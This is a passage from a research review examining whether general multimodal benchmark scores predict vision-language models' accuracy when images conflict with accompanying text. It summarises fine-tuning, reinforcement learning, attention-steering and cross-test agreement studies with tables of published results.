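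Another of their experiments comes close to a conflict test. They took pictures that contained the object in the question and used an image generator to replace that object with something unrelated, which changed the right answer from "yes" to "no". The rest of the scene still suggested the original object.

| Model | POPE accuracy | MME accuracy | Correct after the object was replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
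| Qwen3-VL-4B | 95% | 81% | 73% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97% | 88% | 66% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96% | 92% | 65% |
| InternVL3-8B | 98% | 89% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 94% | 83% | 50% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 94% | 80% | 37% |

The POPE scores are within four points of each other, while the scores after the replacement differ by up to 36. The rank correlation with the last column, calculated from the published figures, is about 0.46 for POPE and 0.26 for MME, the general benchmark. Both tests require the image, but neither predicts the order well in this small group. The smallest Qwen model may lead partly because it tends to say "no", since it also said "yes" least often when the object was present.

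Lan and colleagues also gave the models the option of answering "unknown". With no image, six of the seven models never chose it, and InternVL3-8B chose it 11% of the time. A model that doesn't report a missing image seems unlikely to report one that conflicts with the text, although the researchers didn't test this.

### Checking answers for consistency

Gu, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Annotation-Free Validation of MLLMs*, look for lucky answers without removing the image. They first ask a multiple-choice question in the usual way, then ask about each option separately, as a yes/no question. A model that understands the question should accept the option it chose and reject the others. For option k, the measure is

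joint = √[P(yes to k) × (1 − highest P(yes) for any other option)]

consistency = √[P(choosing k) × joint]

where P is the probability that the model assigns to an answer. The score for a question is the highest consistency that any option reaches. Suppose a model chooses option A with probability 0.9 and accepts it with probability 0.8 when asked about it alone, but also accepts option B with probability 0.5. The joint value is √(0.8 × 0.5), or 0.63, and the consistency is √(0.9 × 0.63), or 0.75. Nobody needs to know the right answer to calculate this.

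Eleven open models scored between 37% and 58% on MMMU in the usual format, but they accepted the right option and rejected all the others on only 4% to 26% of the questions. Accuracy and consistency had a rank correlation of 0.45. Some of the inconsistency may come from the method, because several options can be partly true when a question asks for the best explanation. The measure also can't detect whether a model ignores the image, since a model that relied entirely on the text could be perfectly consistent.

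The researchers also tested the models on NaturalBench, which pairs two similar photographs with two questions whose answers differ between them. A model that ignored the photographs would give each question the same answer for both and be right half the time. NaturalBench therefore measures whether answers depend on the image, but it isn't a conflict test, because nothing in it is false or contradicts common knowledge. On NaturalBench, accuracy and consistency had a rank correlation of 0.79.

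Across the 11 models, MMMU accuracy has a rank correlation of about 0.62 with NaturalBench accuracy and puts about three-quarters of the pairs of models in the right order. MMMU consistency, the stricter measure, has a correlation of only about 0.21. These figures can be calculated from the published scores, but Gu and colleagues don't report them. So MMMU accuracy, which includes lucky guesses, predicted performance on an image-dependent test at least as well as consistency did. With only 11 models, the difference between the two correlations could be due to chance. The NaturalBench results may also contain a copying error, since InternVL2.5 and Qwen2.5-VL have identical figures in three columns.

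### Is it a fault if a question needs no picture?

One defense of MMMU is that it is meant to test expert knowledge and reasoning as well as vision, so a model that answers a biochemistry question correctly from the text alone still deserves credit for knowing biochemistry.

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?*, provide examples that help to judge this reply. They asked people to answer questions from MMMU and two other benchmarks with either the image or the question text hidden, and sorted the questions into four types by what a majority could answer. The answer options were always visible. These are the paper's examples from MMMU:

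| Type | What is enough to answer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant | Either the image or the text | Which pest is damaging a rose bud (aphids) |
| Textual-dominant | The text | Which pathway produces oxaloacetate (the Krebs cycle), beside a drawing of a generic amino acid |
| Visual-dominant | The image | What best explains the trend in a population chart |
| Synergistic | Only both together | Which numbered point on a graph is the resting potential |

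The oxaloacetate question is a fair test of biochemistry but barely tests vision. Zhang and colleagues describe such questions as "not necessarily invalid for all purposes" but as limited evidence that a model must use visual information. The problem with construct validity lies more in what the benchmark is said to measure than in the question itself. MMMU measures expert knowledge, sometimes with pictures, and calling that "visual understanding" is inaccurate.

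A model can also answer correctly without the image by remembering a leaked question or exploiting the way its options were written, neither of which shows knowledge of the subject. Asadi and colleagues found that mentioning the dataset's name significantly raised accuracy without images, which suggests that models had learned something about the benchmarks themselves.

Separating the types automatically is difficult. Zhang and colleagues' method combines an estimate of the information in each question with the results of 14 models given the image, the text, both or neither. It agreed with the human labels on 55% of MMMU questions, compared with 25% for random guessing. Comparing the models' accuracy with and without each input reached 50%. The human labels are also uncertain, because the annotators agreed only moderately. The method may be good enough to describe a benchmark as a whole,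 but not to decide which individual questions to delete.

In another test, the researchers mixed real questions with an equal number of spoiled ones and used the method to select a small subset. On MMMU, subsets at least a tenth of the original size ranked models in nearly the same order as the full benchmark. Using a subset can save time, but the test measures success by agreement with the original ranking, so it can't show whether a benchmark without text-solvable questions would rank models more accurately.

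### Do text-solvable benchmarks predict conflict performance worse?

A benchmark that models can partly solve from the text rewards models that rely on text, and those models should do badly when the text is false. None of these audits tests this conclusion. They measure how much of a score remains without the image, but they don't compare that share with how well the benchmark predicts accuracy when image and text conflict.

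The limited evidence doesn't clearly support the argument. VQAv2, a set of questions about everyday photographs, pairs each question with two images that have different answers, to keep models from succeeding without the image. Yet in the experiment by Deng and colleagues, MathVista accuracy predicted conflict accuracy on VQAv2 far better than clean VQAv2 accuracy did (rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.04), although models can solve much of MathVista without images. In tests by Huang and colleagues, GPT-4o scored 55.16% on MathVista with images and 45.19% without. Guessing would have yielded 32.41%, so GPT-4o kept 56% of its above-chance score when the images were removed.

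Despite the weaknesses already noted, this comparison shows that a benchmark solvable from text alone can be a good predictor of how models perform when image and text conflict. This may be because knowledge and reasoning help a model judge which source to trust, or because developers who train for those skills also train models to handle such conflicts.

The argument is more convincing for images that contradict common knowledge. In those cases, a high score without images could mean that the model relies heavily on its language prior, but the audits don't test this either.

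Researchers could test this directly with few resources. They could run a few dozen models on MMMU-Pro with and without the images, then divide the questions into those that models tend to answer correctly without the image and those that they don't. Using the scores from the runs with images, they could correlate models' accuracy on each group with their accuracy on a separate conflict test. The comparison would be fair only if scores on the two groups were equally reliable. If the argument is right, the questions that need the image should predict conflict accuracy clearly better. If both groups predict it equally well, removing text-solvable questions would make MMMU-Pro a purer test of vision but would not help an insurer predict how models handle forms and photographs that disagree.

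## Training that changes one score and not the other

Finished models differ in size, training data and much else, so comparing them can't isolate the cause of a high score. In a training experiment, researchers change one model in a known way and test it before and after. If its accuracy on conflicting images and text rises while its general score stays the same, the two abilities can be separated in that model.

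General scores and conflict accuracy can still be correlated across the models on the market, even if training can change one without the other. Taller people weigh more on average, even though a diet can change people's weight without changing their height. But if developers can easily raise conflict accuracy without moving the general score, a buyer can't tell from that score which developers have done so.

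### Fine-tuning on 1,000 examples

After comparing ten models, Deng and colleagues fine-tuned two of them, training them further on only 1,000 questions paired with correct answers. The questions were divided equally among five types: text-only questions, ordinary questions about pictures, and questions about pictures with a true, a false or an irrelevant text added. The pictures came from VQAv2 but did not overlap with those in the test. The table gives accuracy before and after fine-tuning.

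| Model and test | Clean | With false text | With true text |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B, VQAv2 | 79.5 → 77.5 | 28.7 → 71.3 | 92.3 → 87.6 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B, DocVQA | 53.6 → 52.2 | 10.0 → 42.8 | 90.8 → 75.5 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B, MathVista | 35.8 → 35.3 | 19.7 → 23.5 | 74.8 → 68.7 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, VQAv2 | 85.5 → 84.2 | 50.8 → 82.7 | 92.8 → 87.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, DocVQA | 90.5 → 90.3 | 57.5 → 84.3 | 95.1 → 93.1 |
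| Qwen2-VL-7B, MathVista | 55.4 → 58.5 | 28.9 → 40.3 | 77.8 → 74.0 |

After training, LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy on VQAv2 rose 43 points when the questions came with false text and fell two points on the clean questions. The model had ranked ninth of ten on conflict accuracy, and its new score is slightly above that of GPT-4o, which had ranked first.

Training lowered LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy on DocVQA with true text by 15 points. True text still raised its accuracy well above the clean score, so the model hadn't learned to ignore text altogether. Its text preference ratio on VQAv2 was about 86% before training, whether the text was true or false. After training, it was 60% for true text and 20% for false text. The text-only examples seem to matter, because models trained without them tended to reject helpful text too.

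Deng and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason why text has so much influence in the first place. If a model learns from N text-only examples and M examples with images, their upper limit on its expected error for inputs with images includes the term

N/(N + M) × ε

where ε is the largest possible gap between the model's errors on the two kinds of data. With nine text-only examples for every one with an image, ε counts at 90% in this limit, but at only 10% in the corresponding limit for text-only inputs. A high limit doesn't prove a high error, however. The argument also applies to ordinary image questions as much as to conflicting ones, so it can't explain why fine-tuning changed conflict accuracy so much more than clean accuracy.

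### Three methods on MMMC

On MMMC, whose questions contain a false assumption, Zhang and colleagues tried three ways to make models notice the error:

- a prompt to check the image before answering
- supervised fine-tuning on 10,000 questions, with answers that point out the error
- reinforcement learning on 1,000 questions, in which the model writes its own answer and receives +1 if the meaning matches the reference answer and −1 if it doesn't

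These are the hallucination rates, with Llama 3.3 70B as the judge. The figures after training are averages of three runs.

| Model | Original | Prompt | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 93.3% | 87.0% | 59.4% | 33.9% |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 82.1% | 82.3% | 85.5% | 57.6% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 69.7% | 50.5% | 45.9% | 33.8% |
| GPT-4o | 59.4% | 60.1% | – | – |
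| Qwen2-VL-7B | 52.4% | 40.1% | 28.6% | 23.5% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 46.6% | 62.1% | 26.9% | 18.0% |

Reinforcement learning gave the lowest rate for each of the five models that the researchers trained. The Llama model that judged the answers also supplied the rewards, so the trained models might have learned to give answers that it scores well. But when a GPT-4o model judged the answers instead, the rates after reinforcement learning were slightly lower still.

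InstructBLIP's improvement isn't real progress, because the average quality of its answers fell from 1.81 to 1.01 on a 0-to-4 scale and it began repeating the same sentence until it reached the length limit. Its hallucination rate also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of nearly 19 points.

Zhang and colleagues then ran the trained models on nine other benchmarks, including MMBench, MMMU and MathVista. LLaVA-v1.5-7B's scores were the most stable. They changed little, although reinforcement learning had greatly changed how the model handled conflicts, cutting its hallucination rate by 59 points. Qwen2-VL-7B's scores hardly changed on most of the nine. InstructBLIP lost about half its MMBench score after fine-tuning, and about three-quarters of its scores on AI2D (diagrams) and MM-Vet (a mix of skills) after reinforcement learning. The paper charts these changes without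 listing the scores, so a loss of a point or two could be hard to see.

Reinforcement learning does not seem to have simply taught LLaVA-v1.5-7B to deny everything. Every MMMC question contains an error, in training as well as in the test, so a model that always replied "The image does not contain that" would have a hallucination rate of zero. MMBench might not expose this habit, because there the model has to choose one of the options. But the habit should have brought the hallucination rate close to zero for every type of error, and after reinforcement learning the model still hallucinated on 25% of questions about missing objects, 39% of those with a wrong attribute and 62% of those with a wrong relation between objects.

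### Training models to report a conflict

Popordanoska and colleagues fine-tuned two weak models on about 15,000 CLASH examples. Each example was equally likely to use the false caption or the original, so that the models wouldn't learn to always report a conflict. The researchers then tested the models with open-ended questions on CLASH and three established benchmarks, including OK-VQA, whose questions about photographs require outside knowledge, and GQA, which focuses on spatial reasoning.

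| Test | LLaVA-1.5-7B | mPLUG-Owl |
|---|---|---|
| CLASH, conflicts reported | 0.0 → 76.9 | 6.6 → 57.5 |
| CLASH, correct with the original captions | 92.8 → 91.2 | 31.6 → 63.1 |
| OK-VQA | 60.8 → 43.9 | 35.4 → 44.2 |
| GQA | 59.0 → 44.6 | 28.1 → 35.1 |
| POPE, random absent objects | 89.6 → 83.4 | 35.3 → 53.1 |

This training changed general performance. LLaVA-1.5-7B lost 14 to 17 points on OK-VQA and GQA, while mPLUG-Owl improved on every benchmark. Much of that improvement probably came from learning to answer in a usable form. Before training, 62% of mPLUG-Owl's answers on the CLASH conflicts fitted none of the expected categories, compared with 7% afterwards. Its original POPE score of 35% was also well below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that it often failed to answer yes or no.

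LLaVA-1.5-7B's loss is harder to explain. Popordanoska and colleagues warn that training for one task can damage performance on others, and recommend mixing in other datasets for a general-purpose model. Deng and colleagues included ordinary questions, and their clean scores barely changed. But they also used a fifteenth as many examples, so the mixture may not be the only reason. More data didn't help on CLASH itself, where LLaVA-1.5-7B reported only 51.8% of the conflicts after training on about 30,000 unfiltered examples.

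Anyone choosing between the two versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B by their OK-VQA or GQA scores would pick the original, even though its free-form answers never identified a conflict in CLASH.

### Eight methods to make models more trustworthy

Zhang and colleagues compared eight existing methods in controlled experiments on some of the tasks in the MultiTrust-X benchmark. The benchmark's overall score has a correlation of 0.69 with general capability.

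| Method | Aim | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | Fewer hallucinations | Further training on answers rated by AI |
| Visual Contrastive Decoding | Fewer hallucinations | Choice of each word, by comparing the model's outputs for the clean image and a corrupted copy |
| FARECLIP, SimCLIP | Resistance to misleading noise | The visual encoder |
| VLGuard, SPA-VL | Safety, fairness and privacy | Further training on safety data |
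| ECSO, ETA | Safety, fairness and privacy | Procedure while the model answers |

None of the eight methods improved every aspect of trustworthiness. The methods meant to reduce hallucination did not reduce safety risks. Training on refusals and replacing the visual encoder often made models safer but less helpful. This trade-off resembles what Taori and colleagues found in image classifiers, where training against misleading noise lowered general accuracy.

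Zhang and colleagues also tried safety examples that reason through the risk before answering. Training on these made the model about as safe as training on refusals did, and preserved more of its general usefulness. Their own method, Reasoning-Enhanced Safety Alignment, combines such examples with the FARECLIP encoder and raised LLaVA-v1.5-7B's overall score by 21 points. Resistance to misleading inputs is one of ten sub-scores, so it can't have contributed more than ten of those points. The comparison is therefore better evidence about how safety training affects general usefulness than about image-text conflict.

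### Steering a model without training it

Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Modality Preference*, changed how four models handle conflict without any training. They worked with attention heads, the components that set how much weight each part of the input gets. To find the heads that matter, they ran each model on a picture with a false description, on the picture alone and on the description alone. They then copied one head's output from a single-source run into the run with both, and measured the change in

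Δ = log p(image's answer) − log p(text's answer)

where p is the probability the model gives to an answer. A head scores high if its output from the picture-only run moves Δ towards the image and its output from the text-only run moves Δ towards the text. Ten examples were enough to pick the top 30 of more than 1,000 heads. During use, the researchers raise the attention scores of the source they trust in those heads and lower those of the other source.

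For the strongest head, the change adds 30 to the attention scores for one source and subtracts 30 from those for the other. Attention weights depend exponentially on these scores, so the ratio between the weights on the two sources changes by a factor of e⁶⁰, or about 10²⁶. That head practically stops using the distrusted source, while most other heads still receive both.

These are the results on MC², the set of 2,000 photographs and descriptions that the ten examples came from. The first three columns show how often the answer followed the image, and the last shows how often it followed the text.

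| Model | Image alone | False text added | Steered to the image | Steered to the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 85.40 | 47.25 | 79.50 | 86.75 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 84.35 | 32.70 | 59.80 | 80.60 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 86.80 | 33.45 | 60.95 | 84.50 |
| InternVL3-8B | 82.50 | 30.10 | 51.70 | 86.00 |

Steering 30 random heads in Qwen3-VL-8B had almost no effect (47.50% when steered to the image), so the choice of heads matters.

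Steering doesn't change the model's trained parameters, so its MMMU and MMBench scores stay the same with steering off. With steering on, its conflict accuracy is 22 to 32 points higher. However, Pan and colleagues don't report either benchmark with steering on, and constant steering could well lower both scores. They also offer an adaptive version that steers harder when the image alone and the text alone lead to different predictions. Its detector caught 83% of the conflicts in a calibration set and correctly identified 74% of the matching pairs, so about a quarter of ordinary inputs would still get fairly strong steering.

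The method also doesn't improve a model's judgment about which source is right, since the user has to name the trusted one. Someone who already knows the text is unreliable would do better to delete it, because all four models were more accurate with the image alone than with steering. Pan and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that steering should be more useful when each source is partly right, but they haven't tested that.

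### Transfer to other conflict tests

Fine-tuning may teach a model the format of one test instead of a general skill. One check is how much of the gap between clean and conflict accuracy closes on tests that supplied no training examples. This can be calculated from the results of Deng and colleagues:

| Test | LLaVA-NeXT-7B | Qwen2-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 (source of the training pictures) | 88% | 96% |
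| DocVQA | 78% | 82% |
| MathVista | 27% | 31% |

The training carried over well to documents and much less to mathematics, in nearly the same proportions for both models. But GPT-4o wrote the added descriptions for all three tests, so the models may have learned to rely less on text in its style. Style can't explain the whole effect, because GPT-4o wrote the true descriptions too, and LLaVA-NeXT-7B followed those far more often than the false ones.

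Brand recognition is a harder check because the false text is an invented brand name in a web page's code. After training, LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy rose from 62.5% to 69.5% and Qwen2-VL-7B's from 86.5% to 88.8%, according to the paper's appendix. LLaVA-NeXT-7B improved more when an irrelevant Wikipedia passage replaced the code, from recognising 16% of the brands to 69%.

Pan and colleagues provide the best evidence across tests by different research groups. They used the heads from their ten MC² examples on CLASH, and the share of answers that followed the image rose from 66.7% to 81.2% for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 51.2% to 77.8% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. CLASH is similar to MC², since both pair everyday photographs with contradictory descriptions. The benefit was smaller on PhD, a hallucination test with added text. When the text was false, Qwen3-VL-8B rose from 64.4% to 70.2%, while just asking it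 to think step by step raised it to 69.1%.

Gains can also transfer poorly between tests with the same kind of conflict. In the video experiment by Qi and colleagues, most of the gain was limited to the dataset that supplied the training clips. For MMMC, the nearest evidence is that LLaVA-NeXT-7B improved on HallusionBench after both kinds of training, but fewer than half of HallusionBench's questions involve a conflict.

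### Making the image worse

Pan and colleagues also ran an experiment that links the two abilities. They blurred the MC² photographs in three steps and tested Qwen3-VL-8B with and without the false text:

| Photograph | Image alone | False text added |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.40 | 47.25 |
| Light blur | 84.10 | 40.00 |
| Medium blur | 77.35 | 14.10 |
| Heavy blur | 65.10 | 3.20 |

Poorer visual information lowers both scores, so a model with better visual perception should also resist false text better, other things being equal. This is a reason to expect general benchmark scores to predict conflict accuracy. But the two scores fall at very different rates. Light blur lowered the score by 1.3 points without the false text and by more than 7 points with it. Few people would take a 1.3-point difference between two models on a leaderboard seriously, yet it could accompany a much larger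 difference when the text is false.

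## Whether conflict tests agree with one another

Training against false text helped models much more on some conflict tests than on others, so these tests may not all measure the same ability. If they rank models differently, no general score can predict all of them well. For k tests whose average correlation with one another is c, the highest average correlation that any single score can have with them is

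√[(1 + (k − 1)c) / k]

If two conflict tests are uncorrelated (c = 0), a general benchmark score can have an average correlation of at most 0.71 with them. For ten uncorrelated tests, the limit is 0.32. In V-FAT, the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, resistance to misleading prompts had a rank correlation of −0.04 between multiple-choice and open answers. No general score could therefore have an average rank correlation above 0.69 with resistance in the two formats. Noise can also lower c, the correlation between tests.

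### Few models have taken two conflict tests

V-FAT and SIGNPOST-Bench, the geolocation test by Li and colleagues, both include Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. Gemini leads by 18 or 28 points in V-FAT, depending on the answer format, and by 31 points in geolocation with false place names. But with only one pair of models to compare, two unrelated tests would favor the same model half the time.

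Some other tests have three or four models in common. The table shows how many pairs of those models rank in the same order on both tests, based on the published scores.

| Tests | Shared models | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion after a correct answer; false place names | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini | 5 of 6 |
| False descriptions of photographs; handwritten notes | GPT-4o, LLaVA-NeXT (7B, 13B, 34B) | 5 of 5, plus a near tie |
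| False descriptions of photographs; questions with false assumptions | GPT-4o, Qwen2-VL-7B, LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 2 of 3 |
| Questions with false assumptions; handwritten notes | GPT-4o, LLaVA-NeXT-7B, LLaVA-1.5-7B | 3 of 3 |
| False place names; false text over video | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3-VL (30B, 235B) | 2 of 3 |
| V-FAT (multiple choice); CounterCount (earlier version) | Qwen3-VL-8B, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemma 3 12B | 2 of 3 |
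| CounterCount (earlier version); photographs with an object replaced | Qwen3-VL (4B, 8B, 32B), Gemma 3 12B | 3 of 6 |

In total, the conflict tests put 22 of 29 pairs (76%) in the same order. That is only slightly higher than the 73% of pairs that accuracy on ordinary questions put in the right order in the persuasion experiment by Zhang and colleagues. If conflict tests measured one distinct ability, they should agree with each other clearly more than with a general score.

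The evidence is limited, though. GPT-4o appears in four of the seven rows, and many of the pairs match a strong model with a much weaker one, which makes it easy for tests to agree on which is better. The three sizes of Qwen3-VL are closer in ability, and the two tests in the last row rank them in opposite orders.

Hallucination tests for language models correlated even more weakly. *CrossCheckGPT* (2024), which introduces a way to rank models by checking their answers against those of other models, lists the rank correlations among nine such tests. They range from −0.72 to 0.67, and 15 of the 36 are negative. The average is 0.06, which means that no single score could have had an average correlation above 0.40 with the nine tests. Even three tests from one collection, HaluEval, correlated at only 0.20 to 0.67. All nine tests are text-only, and the comparison covers only about ten models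 of similar size, so the results are more a reason not to assume that tests labeled "hallucination" measure the same thing than evidence about images.

### When an image persuades more than text

Several experiments have found that models trust text too much. Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, found that many models more readily believe a false passage when they see it as an image. They asked 13 models factual questions five times without any evidence and kept the questions that a model answered the same way every time. They then supplied a passage that contradicted the model's answer, either as typed text or as a picture of the same words. Their measure is

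G = 100 × (I − T) / (I + T)

where I and T are the shares of questions on which the model follows the passage as an image and as text. A positive G means that the image is more persuasive.

Nine of the 13 models had a positive G on each of the two datasets, ConflictQA and NQ-SWAP. On ConflictQA, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest G, 42.86, which means it followed about 53% of the passages shown as images and 21% of those shown as text. GPT-5.4 scored 15.29, GPT-4o scored 9.75 (but −14.74 on NQ-SWAP), and the ten open models all scored between −10 and 5. The finding that images persuade proprietary models most therefore depends heavily on Claude.

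The researchers also gave models a typed passage and an image passage together, each supporting a different wrong answer. Many open models mostly followed whichever passage came last. InternVL3-8B's G was −93.03 with the text last and 58.77 with the image last. Reversing the order changed the favoured source for eight models on ConflictQA and six on NQ-SWAP (seven if one published value lacks a minus sign, as it seems to). In both orders, Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured the image and the two LLaVA models favoured the text.

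Ranking the 13 models by G gives a correlation of only 0.25 between the two orders on ConflictQA, and 0.52 between the two datasets for single passages. Both figures are calculated from the published results, and their 95% intervals include zero. But order doesn't always decide the outcome. *Tri-PvP* (2026) varied the order of images, sound and text for two models. One tended to favour the last source, but bias towards the image was still the most common bias in both models under most conditions.

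These results are compatible with those of Deng and colleagues, who found that models often followed false descriptions of photographs. A model has to interpret a photograph, while a picture of a paragraph contains its answer in words, as typed text does. Lee and colleagues' single passages also contradicted what the model remembered, rather than another source in the prompt. Because models remember different things, Lee and colleagues tested each one on its own set of questions, from 589 to 4,049 on ConflictQA.

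A model may also appear to trust text because it has difficulty reading the image. When Lee and colleagues made Qwen2.5-VL process images in 336-by-336-pixel views, as LLaVA does, its G on NQ-SWAP fell from 9.71 to −37.23, close to LLaVA's −34.92. The smaller views may have made the print harder to read. Resizing LLaVA's images by Qwen's rule raised its G only to −30.91, so image processing is probably not the whole explanation.

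### Strong evidence or a strong preference

A model may follow a caption because the caption is clearer than the picture, or because the model gives text more weight. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, separate the two with a formula:

preference for the text's answer = w_T × e_T + w_V × e_V + prior

Preference is the log odds that the model favours the text's answer over the image's. The e's are the evidence from the text and the image. The researchers measure each by showing the model that source alone and subtracting the prior, which is the model's preference with neither source, from the resulting preference. The w's are the weights the model gives to the two sources.

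Suppose that a caption supplies evidence of +4, a photograph supplies −2 and the prior is 0. With equal weights of 1, the total is +2, so the model gives the caption's answer a probability of 88%. If the text's weight is only 0.6, the total is +0.4 and the probability is still 60%, so the model favours the caption's answer even though it gives the photograph more weight. If better vision doubled the photograph's evidence to −4, the probability would drop to 17% with the same weights.

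Barua and colleagues tested the formula on four small open models by blurring the pictures and replacing words in the passages. They fitted the weights on examples with at most one damaged source, and the formula then explained 69% to 86% of the variation in preferences on examples with both sources damaged. A rule predicting that the model follows the source it is more confident about explained only 45% to 61%.

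With undamaged inputs, the text supplied 1.4 to 3.8 times as much evidence as the image for every model and dataset. Qwen3.5-4B gave text only 56% to 68% as much weight as images, yet it leaned towards the text on RealworldQA, a set of questions about real-world scenes, and towards the image on DocVQA's scanned pages. *When Modalities Conflict* (2025) had similarly found, in six models, that the source a model followed depended on how uncertain it was about each source alone.

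Two valid conflict tests can therefore rank the same models differently if one uses clear pictures and the other uses blurred or difficult ones. As with language priors, general benchmarks should predict conflict accuracy best when the models differ mainly in vision rather than in these weights. But the formula has no term for the order of the sources, so it can't explain the reversals that Lee and colleagues found.

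### What should count as correct

A test that rewards only answers that follow the image is unfair when the caption is the better source. In *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025) avoid this problem by telling the model which source to report. For example, they might show it a picture of a dog with the caption "A photo of a cat" and ask either what is in the image or what the caption says, so each question has one right answer.

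One study tested four models with about 7 billion parameters on five sets of pictures. When the image and caption conflicted, InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision lost far more accuracy in reporting the caption than in reporting the image, so a test that asked only about images would make them look robust. Qwen2.5-VL handled both tasks well except on two sets of tiny pictures, where it often reported the caption when asked about the image. This is consistent with the idea that models follow the text when the visual evidence is weak.

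LLaVA-OneVision's results also show that one conflict test may be a poor predictor of another. The model followed the image more often than the text here, but in the persuasion experiment its 7-billion-parameter version abandoned most of its correct answers about photographs. Repeating a caption's claims and yielding to a user's argument may be quite different behaviours.

Charts raise the same problem when they contradict known facts. *Disentangling Visual and Factual Correctness in LVLMs' Visualization Literacy* (2026) points out that a model may ignore the chart and give the factually correct answer. This is a mistake only if the user wanted a reading of the chart.

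CLASH and SIGNPOST-Bench both test Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Qwen3-VL-30B. CLASH rewards models for reporting the conflict, and with that scoring the two benchmarks rank all three pairs of models in the same order. They agree on only one pair if following the image counts as correct instead.

A model may also do best to decline to answer. Moratelli, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Deflection and Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, tested this with 2,775 questions that require retrieved passages or images. In one condition, relevant and misleading evidence are mixed, so the model should answer. In another, all the evidence is misleading, so it should decline. These are the results for six of the 19 models in the main comparison:

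| Model | Correct, mixed evidence | Wrong, mixed evidence | Declined, misleading evidence only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2-16B | 61.1% | 35.2% | 24.2% |
| GPT-5 | 59.5% | 25.5% | 61.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.0% | 20.5% | 76.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 45.2% | 49.5% | 13.7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 32.1% | 8.5% | 88.3% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 23.5% | 14.9% | 83.8% |

Across all 19 models, how often a model declines to answer when the evidence is misleading has a rank correlation of −0.33 with its accuracy when the evidence is mixed, though the interval runs from −0.69 to 0.16. It has a correlation of 0.92 with how often the model avoids wrong answers when the evidence is mixed. Both correlations are calculated from the published scores. Caution therefore looks like a consistent trait within this test, and the most cautious models are often not the most accurate.

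Which model is better depends on how much harm errors do. Claude Opus 4 beats GPT-5 on questions with mixed evidence if a wrong answer does more than about 1.6 times as much harm as a correct one does good, and declining to answer does no harm. An insurer that can send doubtful claims to a person may well prefer Claude, even though it answers far fewer questions correctly.

The prompt can also change this ranking. With mixed evidence and no instruction to decline when unsure, Mistral Small 3.1 was right 57.7% of the time and Claude Opus 4 37.7%. With the strictest version of that instruction, Mistral fell to 9.2% and Claude only to 32.0%. Testing with just one of these prompts would not show how much Mistral's accuracy depends on the wording.

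### Three readings of a divergence

If a model ranks near the top on MMMU-Pro and near the bottom on a conflict test, its general score may overstate its visual skill, the model may rely unusually heavily on text, or the conflict test may be flawed. More than one of these can be true.

The simplest way to check a model's visual skill is to ask it ordinary questions about the conflict test's own images. In *CAER* (2026), several open models answered 57% to 74% of such questions correctly. InternVL3-8B scored 69.70%, but false premises about the same images often misled it. The paper concludes that the main problem is how models use visual evidence. That is plausible, though correcting a false claim may require more detail from a picture than answering an ordinary question does.

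Correcting one possible cause of error at a time gives more information. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (2026) does this for questions about the subject of a photograph by sharpening the image, supplying relevant facts or naming the subject in the question. A similar experiment on conflict could enlarge the disputed detail and leave the caption unchanged. If the model then answered correctly, poor vision would be a good explanation for its earlier error. If it could describe the enlarged detail but still followed the caption, the weight it gives to text would be a more likely cause.

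A real disposition to trust text should appear across tests once researchers have allowed for the strength of the evidence, and it should help the model when the text is right and the image is out of date. The weights Barua and colleagues measured provide some evidence that such preferences are stable. Qwen3.5-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash favoured visual evidence on all three datasets, and weights fitted with one kind of damage to the inputs also worked for another. But Qwen2.5-VL-3B weighted the two sources almost equally on documents and favoured text by about 45% on everyday photographs, so a weight measured on one kind of material may not apply to another.

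If a model's rank changes when researchers reorder the sources, reword the false text or accept correct answers in another form, the most likely explanation is a flawed test. Some of these changes can matter in real use, but then the score describes the model under one set of conditions, not its general resistance to conflict. The choice of questions can also distort a ranking. Moratelli and colleagues kept only questions that four open models got wrong without retrieved evidence, then included those four models in the comparison. Without that evidence, the open models in the main comparison scored 5% or less and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 27.0%. The researchers suspect that Gemini had seen some of the questions in training, but the selection also put the four open models at a disadvantage.

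Researchers could test the same few dozen models on MMMU-Pro and at least three conflict tests, each with clean versions and two answer formats, then rank the models by effective robustness on each conflict test. If those rankings agreed with one another but not with the MMMU-Pro ranking, they would suggest a disposition separate from what MMMU-Pro measures. If the rankings disagreed even between two formats of the same test, that test would need to be fixed before anyone used it to judge a general benchmark.
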